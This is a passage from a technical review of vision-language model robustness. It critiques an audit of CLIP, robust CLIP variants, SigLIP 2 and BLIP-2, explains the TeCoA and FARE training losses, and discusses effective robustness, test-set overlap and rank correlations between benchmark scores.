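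| Language-induced | Ten animals | Outlines from Grounded-Segment-Anything | Questions and answers from GPT-4o |

### Results

In classification, CLIP did worst on the language-induced images, with 38.25% accuracy. Guessing among ten animals would give 10%. Robust CLIP got 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, the photographs of objects with misleading labels. Jia and colleagues report that Robust CLIP did worse than standard CLIP in most of the adversarial tests, although the two have comparable accuracy on ImageNet-1K. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly all conditions.

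These figures seem to be averages over each family, which may mix encoders of different sizes. Size matters a good deal, since OpenAI's ViT-L/14 beat its smaller ViT-B/32 by 25 points on the hard photographs of CounterAnimal. A fairer comparison would pair each robust encoder with the CLIP encoder it started from.

In segmentation, all the models did reasonably well on PhraseCut and much worse on language-induced images and on pictures with added words. SigLIP 2 again kept the most accuracy. Added words hardly affected BLIP-2, but its segmentation was poor anyway, particularly on ImageNet-A and the language-induced images, so it had less accuracy to lose. (The team defines its second segmentation measure as pixel accuracy but calls it precision in the results. Precision normally means the share of marked pixels that lie on the object, which is a different quantity.)

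In question answering, accuracy fell under every adversarial condition. The PaLiGemma2 models, which Jia and colleagues list under SigLIP 2, were the most stable. BLIP-2 models with FLAN-T5 were more robust to added words and language-induced images than BLIP-2 models with OPT.

In the test on language-induced images, the unusual descriptions went to the image generator, Z-Image. CLIP received the finished pictures and plain class sentences, and it failed on strange pictures, such as green dogs in fog. The results therefore don't support Jia and colleagues' claim that CLIP is vulnerable to "subtle linguistic variation".

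It is also unclear which pictures these were. Jia and colleagues describe 160 images per animal in one place and 100 in another. They may have selected 100 of the 160, in which case the selection rule matters. If a model classified 60 of the 160 correctly (37.5%), its accuracy on 100 of them could be anything from 0% to 60%. They also don't name the classifier that the genetic search was designed to fool. If it was one of the CLIP encoders, the selection effect may have lowered that encoder's score.

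### How robust CLIP learns to resist noise

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), from Mao and colleagues, is the older of the two training methods. Ordinary adversarial training trains a model on images with noise computed to fool it, but this damages CLIP's match between images and text. TeCoA tries to preserve that match. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains that TeCoA moves the noisy image's vector towards that of the sentence for the right class and away from those of the sentences for the wrong classes.

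Write $\phi(x)$ for the image vector and $\psi(t_k)$ for the vector of the sentence for class $k$. For a picture $x$ of class $y$, the TeCoA loss is

$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}}.$$

Training alternates between searching for the altered picture $z$ with the highest loss, changing no colour value by more than $\varepsilon$, and adjusting the encoder to reduce the loss on that picture. The original TeCoA searched for $z$ in two small steps with $\varepsilon=1/255$. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), later work got better results with ten steps and a different optimiser.

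Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) did that later work in *Robust CLIP*, which also introduced FARE. They saw two problems with TeCoA. First, it fine-tunes the encoder using the class names of one dataset, ImageNet, so it may distort the vectors for everything else. Second, it uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector. If the original encoder gives a picture the vector (3, 4) and the fine-tuned one gives it (6, 8), both vectors point the same way, so classification is unaffected. But LLaVA's language model was trained on vectors of the original length and now gets one twice as long.

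FARE uses no class names at all. Its loss is

$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original CLIP encoder. The vector of the noisy picture should stay close to the one that original CLIP gives the clean picture. In the example, the move from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would cost 9 + 16 = 25, so FARE discourages it.

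Both methods work well against the noise they target. Noise of up to 2/255 reduced CLIP's average accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1% to zero, while FARE trained at 4/255 still averaged 45.9% under the same noise. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as a false claim about vaccines. With noise of up to 4/255, they succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with either robust encoder trained at that strength. The fine-tuning takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

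FARE can't be expected to correct natural failures, though, because it trains the encoder to match original CLIP's embedding of the clean picture, including any mistakes. If original CLIP places the picture of the clock with the note closest to "taxi", a perfectly trained FARE encoder would too.

### Does the training make natural failures worse?

Training is imperfect, so the vectors drift. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between an image and a text can change by at most twice the distance the image vector moves, divided by the vector's length. If a vector of length 10 moves by 0.1 (both numbers are invented), each similarity can change by up to 0.02, and the gap between two classes by up to 0.04. That is too little to change the answer for a picture whose right class leads by 0.05, but it could be enough if the lead is 0.02. Hard photographs tend to have small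 leads, so the same drift should reduce robust CLIP's accuracy more on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, even if the training does not target natural adversarial items.

The same study's clean results are a useful check on the audit. The first four columns of scores are classification accuracies. The last two are LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary questions and on TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the picture. The fractions are the strength of the noise used in training.

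| Encoder | ImageNet | Artistic renditions | Sketches | Average of 13 sets | VQA-v2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 87.9 | 59.6 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 37.1 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 67.0 | 71.7 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 56.7 | 61.1 | 68.3 | 27.6 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 58.4 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 24.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 63.2 | 20.7 |

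The stronger TeCoA encoder matches original CLIP on ImageNet but scores 13.6 points lower on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and 18.9 points lower across the 13 datasets. So the general direction of the audit's finding looks right, though the risk wasn't quite "previously unknown," which is how Jia and colleagues describe it. But the size of the loss depends heavily on the method, and averaging six robust CLIPs hides this variation. The weaker FARE encoder loses 2.4 points on renditions and nothing on sketches.

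The TextVQA results make the low score on RTA-100 harder to explain. With the stronger TeCoA encoder, LLaVA loses 44% of its TextVQA score but only 15% of its VQA-v2 score, so this encoder has apparently become worse at reading text, which might be expected to make misleading labels affect it less. Perhaps its ability to recognize objects has declined even more than its ability to read, in which case it would also do badly on the same objects without labels. This can't be tested on RTA-100 because the dataset has no unlabelled copies of its images.

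In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of LLaVA around different encoders and tested them on images with 15 types of corruption at five severities. One encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as CLIP ViT-L/14 but was adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of image-text pairs. The table shows how much each model's score drops from the mildest severity to the harshest, as a percentage of its score at the mildest.

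| Corruption | CLIP, captions | FARE, captions | AdvXLCLIP-L, captions | CLIP, questions | FARE, questions | AdvXLCLIP-L, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 60.8 | 7.8 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| Low contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 13.3 | 30.7 | 37.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 23.8 | 14.8 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Average of all 15 | 24.3 | 51.6 | 35.7 | 12.7 | 18.3 | 13.9 |

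FARE loses more than original CLIP under 13 of the 15 corruptions in captioning and 12 of the 15 in question answering. It loses more even under random noise. The measure leaves out any loss between the clean picture and the mildest severity, and it divides by each model's own score, which makes a weaker model's losses look larger. But FARE's clean captioning score is only about 10% below CLIP's, which can't explain why FARE loses 84% in fog and CLIP loses 14%.

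The results for fog and low contrast suggest a mechanism. Both conditions squeeze the differences between light and dark into fewer steps of brightness, so an encoder trained to ignore changes of up to four steps may well ignore some of the remaining outlines. This could matter for the audit too, because "foggy" was one of the most common words in the descriptions that Zhu and colleagues' original search found.

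Malik and colleagues conclude that encoders with large-scale adversarial training handle corruptions better than earlier robust encoders. This holds on average, but original CLIP loses less performance than AdvXLCLIP-L in captioning and slightly less in question answering.

AdvXLCLIP-H had adversarial training on web data only, while AdvXL-H also had adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet afterwards. On clean pictures, the web-only version scored 42.26% on TextVQA, the fine-tuned version 20.96%, and LLaVA with the original CLIP 42.86%. A model can therefore keep its reading ability after adversarial training, at least with a larger encoder than CLIP ViT-L/14. Most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning on ImageNet, a much narrower collection.

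None of this directly tests robust CLIP on natural adversarial items. The missing control is a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet for the same number of steps without noise. If it did as badly on ImageNet-A and RTA-100, the fine-tuning itself, rather than the resistance to noise, would explain the poor results. Newer methods might also behave differently. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists two that Jia and colleagues did not test: PMG-AFT, which also keeps the model's predictions close to those of original CLIP, and AdvFLYP, which fine-tunes on image-text pairs from the web.

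### Comparing encoders or whole systems?

Jia and colleagues say their main target is the image encoder. In question answering, however, the CLIP encoders work with an LSTM and a small network that relates the question to parts of the image, while the SigLIP encoder in PaLiGemma2 works with Gemma 2, a modern language model. If PaLiGemma2 does better, either its image encoder or its language model could be responsible. In the sticky-note tests, LLaVA's accuracy varied widely with the language model, even when the image encoder was the same.

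PaLiGemma2 uses SigLIP-So400m, an encoder from the earlier SigLIP family, rather than SigLIP 2. The question-answering results are therefore not direct evidence about SigLIP 2, and the claim that it does best on all three tasks is supported only by the classification and segmentation results.

The comparison between BLIP-2's language models has a similar flaw. One of the OPT models was given a few worked examples before each question, while the other BLIP-2 models were given none. Jia and colleagues also report that FLAN-T5 variants are slightly more robust in segmentation. But segmentation uses only BLIP-2's frozen image encoder and the added decoder, so the language model shouldn't affect the result. If the variants share an image encoder, the difference probably comes from chance or from how the decoders were trained.

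CLIP and robust CLIP at least have the same attachments, so comparing them is safer, but the results still depend on how the team trained those attachments. A segmentation decoder trained on original CLIP's features would put robust CLIP at a disadvantage, because fine-tuning has changed those features. TeCoA would probably be at the greatest disadvantage, since nothing in its loss keeps the features close to the originals. Training a new decoder for every encoder would avoid this problem. Malik and colleagues did the equivalent for question answering by training a new LLaVA model for each encoder, with the same language model and procedure.

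### Labels made by other models

ImageNet-A comes with class labels but no outlines, so Jia and colleagues used Grounded-Segment-Anything, an automatic segmentation system, to draw them. This saves a lot of work, but the system can make mistakes on the same difficult photographs as the models being tested. Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels and the system marks 1,200, of which 800 lie on the object. A model that outlined the object perfectly would get an IoU of 800/1,400, or 57%, while a model that marked the same 1,200 pixels as the system would get 100%.

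GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers for ImageNet-A and the generated animals. Its NaturalBench results suggest that it could easily misread some of these pictures. Its wording can also make a question impossible for some systems to get right. Question-answering systems like the one attached to CLIP usually pick from a fixed list of common VQA-v2 answers. If GPT-4o's answer is "dragonfly" and the list has only "bug", the system will be marked wrong under exact match, however good its image encoder is. PaLiGemma2 can write any word, so it avoids this problem. Having people check a few hundred of the outlines and answers would show how serious these problems are.

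### Missing clean versions

The sets with added words are the best controlled part of the audit. ImageNet-typo, PhraseCut with words and VQA-v2 with words all have clean originals, so each accuracy drop measures the effect of the words and of any part of the picture they cover.

ImageNet-A and the language-induced images have no such originals. ImageNet-1K contains different photographs and five times as many classes as ImageNet-A, so several effects contribute to the difference between a model's scores on the two. Ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes would be a better baseline, although they still wouldn't be matched pairs. For the animals, the team could have used Z-Image to generate plain pictures of a dog or a horse, as Zhu and colleagues did with Midjourney. Comparing CLIP's error rate on those with its 61.75% error rate on the language-induced images would show how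 much of the error comes from the unusual content rather than from the generator.

### Three ways of looking inside

Jia and colleagues also inspected the image encoders to find out why they fail. They began with heatmaps of the regions that influence a prediction. A vision transformer has many attention heads, small units that each decide how much every patch of the image draws on every other patch. The method takes the attention weights $A$ of each head, multiplies them by the gradient of the class score (how much the score would change if the weights did), drops negative values and averages over the heads:

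$$\bar{A}=\mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\right].$$

It then combines the results across layers. On pictures with misleading text, CLIP's heatmaps shifted from the object to the words. Robust CLIP's heatmaps were smoother but still responded to words, while BLIP-2 and SigLIP 2 relied mostly on words when the object was unclear. On ImageNet-A, only SigLIP 2 stayed focused on the object. On the language-induced images, the heatmaps for the CLIP models and BLIP-2 drifted to irrelevant regions, and SigLIP 2's showed no clear shift in the cases examined.

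These are selected examples, so they can't show how often each pattern occurs. A bright region also doesn't prove that the region caused the error. Researchers could test that by painting over the words and checking whether the answer changes, as the clean copies in SCAM allow.

The second inspection used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an encoder's activations as a combination of many candidate features, of which only a few are active for any one image. It learns to rebuild the activations $v$ as $\hat{v}$ while keeping the feature activations $\varphi(v)$ few and small:

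$$L(v)=\lVert v-\hat{v}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\varphi(v)\rVert_1.$$

For each feature, the team measured how often it was active, how strongly, and its label entropy, which is low if the feature responds to only a few classes. ImageNet-1K mostly activated strong features with high entropy. The adversarial sets activated many rare features with low entropy. Jia and colleagues infer that difficult images shift activation from the model's main features to specialised, less reliable ones.

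A simpler explanation is that entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, which is about 10 bits for ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, 7.6 for ImageNet-A's 200, 6.6 for RTA-100 and 3.3 for the ten animals. A feature that is active on only five images can't exceed 2.3 bits, and smaller datasets produce more such features. So label entropy would tend to be lower on the adversarial sets even if every picture in them were easy. Jia and colleagues don't mention correcting for this. A simple control would be a random sample of ImageNet-1K with equally few classes and images.

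In the third inspection, the team masked one attention head of CLIP at a time and measured accuracy again. On pictures with misleading text, masking some heads changed accuracy by more than 15%, so the team identified those heads as critical. They found no consistent pattern for CLIP on ImageNet-A or the language-induced images, or for BLIP-2 and SigLIP 2 on any of the sets.

This is the only causal inspection, since it changes the model and measures the result. The effect is too large to be luck. If switching off a head changed 10% of the answers on 1,000 photographs at random, accuracy would typically move by about one point, and even the largest of several hundred such changes would be around three points. The result also fits Liu and colleagues' defence, which suppresses such heads. Switching off heads, like other defences against misleading text, needs testing on correctly labelled objects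 too. Switching off single heads also misses any function that several heads share, which may be why the team found nothing for ImageNet-A.

In their conclusion, Jia and colleagues say they demonstrated improvements from attention head pruning and "contrastive adversarial training". The masking experiment gives some support to pruning, but they don't report training a model with contrastive adversarial training, which they only recommend elsewhere in the paper. The recommendation is also odd, because TeCoA is text-guided contrastive adversarial training, and two of the robust CLIPs they criticise were trained that way.

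### Tracing failures to components

Dreyer and colleagues went further in 2025 by measuring how much each feature contributes to a prediction. They trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 components on the last layer of several CLIP encoders. If $a_j$ is the activation of component $j$ and $y$ is the similarity between image and text, its contribution is approximately

$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j},$$

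which estimates how far the similarity would fall without that component. They checked these estimates by actually switching components off, starting with the ones that seemed most important. The similarity fell faster than when they ordered components by the other methods they tried. This check makes their attributions better evidence of cause than the audit's heatmaps.

To find failures, they recorded how much each component normally contributes to a class and looked for pictures of other things where it contributed far more. For example, if a component usually adds 0.001 to the similarity for "crane", with a standard deviation of 0.002, then a picture where it adds 0.012 is 5.5 standard deviations above normal. The method flags any picture more than 3 standard deviations above normal, and a person then inspects it.

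This search found over 220 failure cases of four types: words with two meanings ("crane"), compound nouns ("Egyptian cat"), writing in the image, and things that merely tend to appear with a class. As with other searches for failures, the number isn't an error rate.

Double meanings and compound nouns are problems with the class names, so inspecting the image encoder alone, as Jia and colleagues did, is unlikely to reveal them. Auditors could blame the encoder for an error that a clearer class name would have prevented. Dreyer and colleagues found that adding a template such as "an image of" helped more with writing in pictures than with double meanings. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors, which doesn't use class names, handled both problems better but relied more on things that merely accompany a class.

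They also tested one such classifier on skin lesions, using a version of CLIP built for that purpose. Two of the components that counted most towards "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink background. When the team added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as expected if the classifier treated red as a sign of a harmless lesion. After they retrained the classifier with random changes to the red component, adding red lowered melanoma accuracy by about 5 points instead of 21.

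## How the results compare with leaderboard scores

Most studies so far report how much a model's accuracy drops from a standard test set to a difficult condition. Readers often use that one number to answer three separate questions: whether accuracy falls, whether the ranking of models changes, and whether a model does better than its standard score predicts.

An example from Taori and colleagues shows the difference between accuracy, ranking and robustness. Model A gets 80% on the standard set and 75% under the new condition, while model B gets 90% and 76%. Both models lose accuracy, and B stays ahead of A. But A loses only 5 points and B loses 14, so A may well be unusually robust for a model with its standard score. To find out, we need to know what other models with a standard score of 80% get under the new condition.

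### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under the new condition minus the accuracy predicted from its standard score. The prediction comes from a line fitted to a group of reference models. If $a_1$ is the standard accuracy and $a_2$ the accuracy under the new condition, then

$$\rho=a_2-\beta(a_1),\qquad \operatorname{logit}\beta(a_1)=w\,\operatorname{logit}(a_1)+b,$$

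where $\operatorname{logit}(a)=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ is the log-odds of being right. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so the step from 90% to 95% is as long as the step from 50% to 68%. They also keep the prediction below 100%, which a straight line through the plain percentages might not.

Suppose the line fitted to the reference models has $w=1$ and $b=-0.7$ (invented values). Model A's 80% has log-odds of 1.39. Subtracting 0.7 leaves 0.69, so the line predicts 66.5% for A. A scored 75%, so its effective robustness is +8.5 points. The line predicts 81.7% for model B, which scored 76%, so its effective robustness is -5.7 points.

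The line often fits well. Taori and colleagues used 78 classifiers trained only on ImageNet as their reference models. The standard score explained nearly all the variation between these models on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by following ImageNet's original procedure, and 95% of it on ObjectNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found similar lines for satellite images and several other kinds of data. In their experiments, longer training, more training images of the same kind or a different architecture moved a model along the line.

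On sets like these, models rank almost exactly as they do on the standard leaderboard, and a drop in scores is expected. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so the drop reflects a weakness in the models, but very few models avoid it. EfficientNet-L2, a network trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 when the line predicted a loss of 8.6, so its effective robustness was only 1.1 points.

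A model can also gain effective robustness by losing standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on short runs of video frames and scored each run by its worst prediction. Networks trained to resist computed pixel noise were on average 6.7 points above the line, yet the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on this test than an ordinary ResNet-50. Their standard accuracy had fallen so far that the line predicted a very low score. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the accuracy of the modified model minus that of the original model under the same condition. A useful method has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

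### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues also found cases where the standard score predicts little. In one dataset, models judge whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on patches from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on patches from the new one. The fit was also poor when the team added random noise to small photographs, with the standard score explaining 44% of the variation. That figure rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

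Their mathematical model helps to explain why filtered test sets are a problem. It has two classes, whose examples scatter around the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The new condition multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, moves it a distance $\beta$ in some direction $\Delta$ and multiplies the scatter by $\gamma$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, the two accuracies are related by

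$$\Phi^{-1}(a_2)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_1)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cos(\theta,\Delta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit, a scaling very similar to log-odds. The first term is a straight line. The second depends on how the direction of the change lines up with the particular model. If the direction is random and the data have 100,000 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 0.003, so the second term hardly matters and all models fall on the line.

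That no longer holds if someone chooses the direction after looking at a model. With $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$ and $\beta/(\gamma\sigma)=0.5$, a model with 90% standard accuracy scores 81.5% after a change in a random direction, but 65.4% after a change directly opposite to its weights. Another model with similar weights would lose almost as much. Adversarial filtering works in much the same way.

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 models misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's level, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Because no single line fits both groups, they fitted a separate line to each. Some later studies of effective robustness leave out ImageNet-A for this reason. Effective robustness therefore works worst on the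 kind of test set that people most often call natural adversarial.

Models with better standard scores can even do worse under new conditions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with nuisance features (parts of the input irrelevant to the task) can be enough to cause this. Shortcut features can have the same effect. Writing in an image may be such a shortcut, since the sticky notes misled OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 far more often than its ViT-B-32, which has the lower ImageNet score.

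### Is CLIP more robust than its score predicts?

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes largely from measurements of effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet-trained classifiers lose 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose 6.

To find the cause of CLIP's robustness, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. They trained CLIP models on the photographs and this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs and their class labels. The CLIP models fell on roughly the same line as ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from captions did not make them more robust. The researchers concluded that CLIP's robustness comes from the variety of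 its training images. Captions help only indirectly, by letting people train on images that nobody has sorted into classes. The comparison is well controlled, but the models were weak, since the best CLIP model trained on these photographs got just 31.5% on ImageNet.

The main objection is that the reference models were trained on ImageNet's own training photographs, which gives them an advantage on ImageNet's test set that they partly lose elsewhere. CLIP never had that advantage, so its ImageNet score is low for its general ability, and the line predicts too low a score for it on other test sets. Miller and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet and never on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, rose further above the CIFAR-10 line than CLIP did. This is probably because they weren't trained on CIFAR-10, rather than because ImageNet training made them unusually robust.

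*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet-trained models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images. The YFCC models looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the standard test set, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the standard was a test set held out from YFCC. The accuracies on ImageNetV2 were the same in both analyses.

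Their remedy is to predict from both standard scores at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b.$$

Here $x$ is accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ is accuracy on the other training collection's test set. The table shows effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over four test sets.

| CLIP models | ImageNet score only | Both standard scores |
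|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC by the team | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on LAION by the team | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Downloaded OpenCLIP models trained on LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |

Adding a second predictor always improves the fit to the models used for fitting, but that can't explain the last row, because the team didn't use the downloaded models to fit the plane. The downloaded models keep some of their advantage on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, where they are 7.49 points above the prediction.

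Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. This is right if the question is whether CLIP's training method adds something beyond accuracy on its own kind of data. It matters less to somebody choosing a model, because a model that recognises more sketches than another does so whichever baseline is used to measure effective robustness. The LAION collection probably contains plenty of drawings and paintings, so adjusting for accuracy on LAION may discount part of the ability that a user wants.

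The remedy also requires a test set that matches each model's training data. Most of the leading generative VLMs have private training data, so nobody outside the companies that built them can make a matching test set.

### Test photographs in the training data

Photographs collected from the web can end up both in a test set and in a model's training data. Suppose a model gets 70% of new photographs right, but 5% of a test set was in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score is then

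$$0.95\times 70\%+5\%=71.5\%.$$

The extra 1.5 points equal the effective robustness that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2 for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. So even a small overlap could account for a gain of that size, but a gain of 6 points would require an overlap of 20%. Shi and colleagues report that CLIP's creators considered direct overlap unlikely.

If the training data overlaps with the standard test set, the standard score rises, and so does the adversarial score predicted from it, which makes the model look less robust. Overlap with the adversarial set has the opposite effect, so researchers have to search the training data for both test sets to correct effective robustness for overlap.

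Training images that merely resemble the test images are harder to deal with than copies, because a search for duplicates won't find them. On ImageNet-R, which consists of renditions such as paintings, some models trained on extra data scored up to 29.1 points above the accuracy predicted from their ImageNet scores. Taori and colleagues asked the team that trained the Instagram models how many renditions their data contained, because a model that has already seen many paintings of dogs isn't facing a new condition when it sees another.

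### Does the standard score predict how encoders fail?

Tu and colleagues looked at individual causes of difficulty. They tested 84 CLIP models, another 44 fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 ImageNet models without image-text training. The test set was ImageNet-X, which consists of ordinary ImageNet test photographs labeled with what is unusual in each, such as the pose or the lighting. For ten such factors, they plotted accuracy on the affected photographs against accuracy on the whole set.

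CLIP models were above the trend of the other models on six factors: small objects, large objects, and unusual colours, shapes, textures and subcategories. They were below it on pose and on objects only partly in view, and about level with it on background. A single effective-robustness score would average these strengths and weaknesses. The weakness on pose fits OpenCLIP's poor results on rotated objects. The background result doesn't contradict CounterAnimal, because CounterAnimal used backgrounds chosen because a CLIP model did poorly on them.

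Within one source of training data, a higher standard score usually did mean higher accuracy on the difficult photographs. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trends. But OpenAI's training collection gave different ones. For the same overall accuracy, LAION models were better on unusual shapes, and models trained on OpenAI's collection were better on background and pose. An ImageNet score is therefore a reasonable guide when choosing between two LAION encoders, but a poorer one when the encoders learned from different data. (ImageNet-X also makes the relationship look a little closer than it is, because the affected photographs count towards the overall score too.)

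A plain accuracy gap can give almost the opposite picture of CLIP. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) sorted the photographs in each ImageNet class by the strength of features that merely accompany the class, such as water around an otter. It then subtracted each model's accuracy on photographs where these features were weak from its accuracy on those where they were strong. All 89 models were less accurate when these features were weak. CLIP had the largest gap, and models trained to resist pixel noise had the smallest. The study tests something different from ImageNetV2, so both findings can be true. But it measures robustness without a reference line, and accuracy in the middle of the scale can change more than accuracy near the top.

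The gaps for individual classes were very similar across models, which suggests that training data matter more than the training method. Fang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with quite different experiments.

### Does the ranking of generative VLMs carry over?

For generative VLMs, there is no agreed set of reference models for fitting a line. A rank correlation needs none, because it only compares two orderings. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation is

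$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

The scores that Saxena and colleagues published for nine models can be used to calculate one. The scores are percentage accuracies on MMBench with intact images and under the setting that harmed each model most.

| Model | Intact | Worst case | Rank, intact | Rank, worst case |
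|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 61.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 60.0 | 2 | 3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 57.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 55.4 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 62.1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 54.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 57.2 | 7 | 5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 55.8 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 85.3 | 53.2 | 9 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 46.5, so the rank correlation is $1-279/720=0.61$. With only nine models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. The standard ranking appears to be some guide, but the model that does best under the worst damage was only tied for fifth in it.

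The same calculation for average accuracy over all 133 settings gives 0.85. Most settings do little harm, so they are unlikely to change the ranking much. Both correlations are probably a bit too high for other questions, because a model that was lucky with this sample of questions was lucky in both scores. But the nine intact scores lie within 5.4 points of each other, so the standard ranking is partly due to chance, which lowers the correlation. On MMMU-Pro, where the intact scores span almost 11 points, the worst-case correlation is 0.81. However, images matter much less there, so damaging them leaves most of what determines the scores unchanged.

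These correlations are for damaged images and may not hold for adversarial questions such as those in NaturalBench. The ranking can shift considerably when a test also rewords the questions. Among the four models compared earlier on aerial images, GeoChat ranked second on the original questions and last on the versions with added cloud and reworded questions.

### Comparing drops from different tests

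OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost 15 points on CounterAnimal's hard backgrounds, and a version that takes larger images lost 65 to handwritten notes. The tests differ in several ways that make the two drops incomparable, so the figures don't show that writing is about four times as harmful as an unusual background.

How far a model's accuracy drops under a difficult condition depends partly on its starting accuracy. Suppose a condition lowers the log-odds of a right answer by 1 for every model. A model that starts at 95% accuracy then loses 7.5 percentage points, one at 75% loses 22.5 and one at 20% loses 11.6. The condition is equally hard for all three by this measure, but the second model's drop is three times the first's.

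Chance levels differ too. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with chance level $c$, its accuracy is $k+(1-k)c$, so

$$k=\frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

A fall from 90% to 60% on yes-or-no questions means $k$, the share of questions the model answers without guessing, fell from 80% to 20%. With 1,000 classes, the same fall means $k$ fell from 90% to 60%. Scoring the same answers by group accuracy changes the size of the drop again.

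Both scores also have to cover the same classes. ImageNet-A includes only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If the standard score covers all 1,000, the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-A looks about 15 points smaller for an ordinary classifier such as ResNet-50 than if it covers only those 200. Taori and colleagues avoid this by restricting the standard set to the classes in the other test.

Filtering a test against a model makes scores drop more for similar models, and the effect may not last. Taori and colleagues cite Swag, a language test that its creators filtered against models. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%, so the original 26-point gap with the human expert was mostly due to weaknesses in the older models.

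The next table lists the usual measures, with the values for models A and B from the start of this section.

| Measure | A | B | What it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute accuracy | 75% | 76% | How often is the model right under the new condition? | Rewards a high standard score as well as robustness |
| Accuracy drop | 5 points | 14 points | How many points does the condition cost? | Shrinks near 100% and near chance |
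| Relative drop | 6% | 16% | What share of its standard accuracy does the model lose? | Counts lucky guesses as accuracy, and can look small for a model that is poor throughout |
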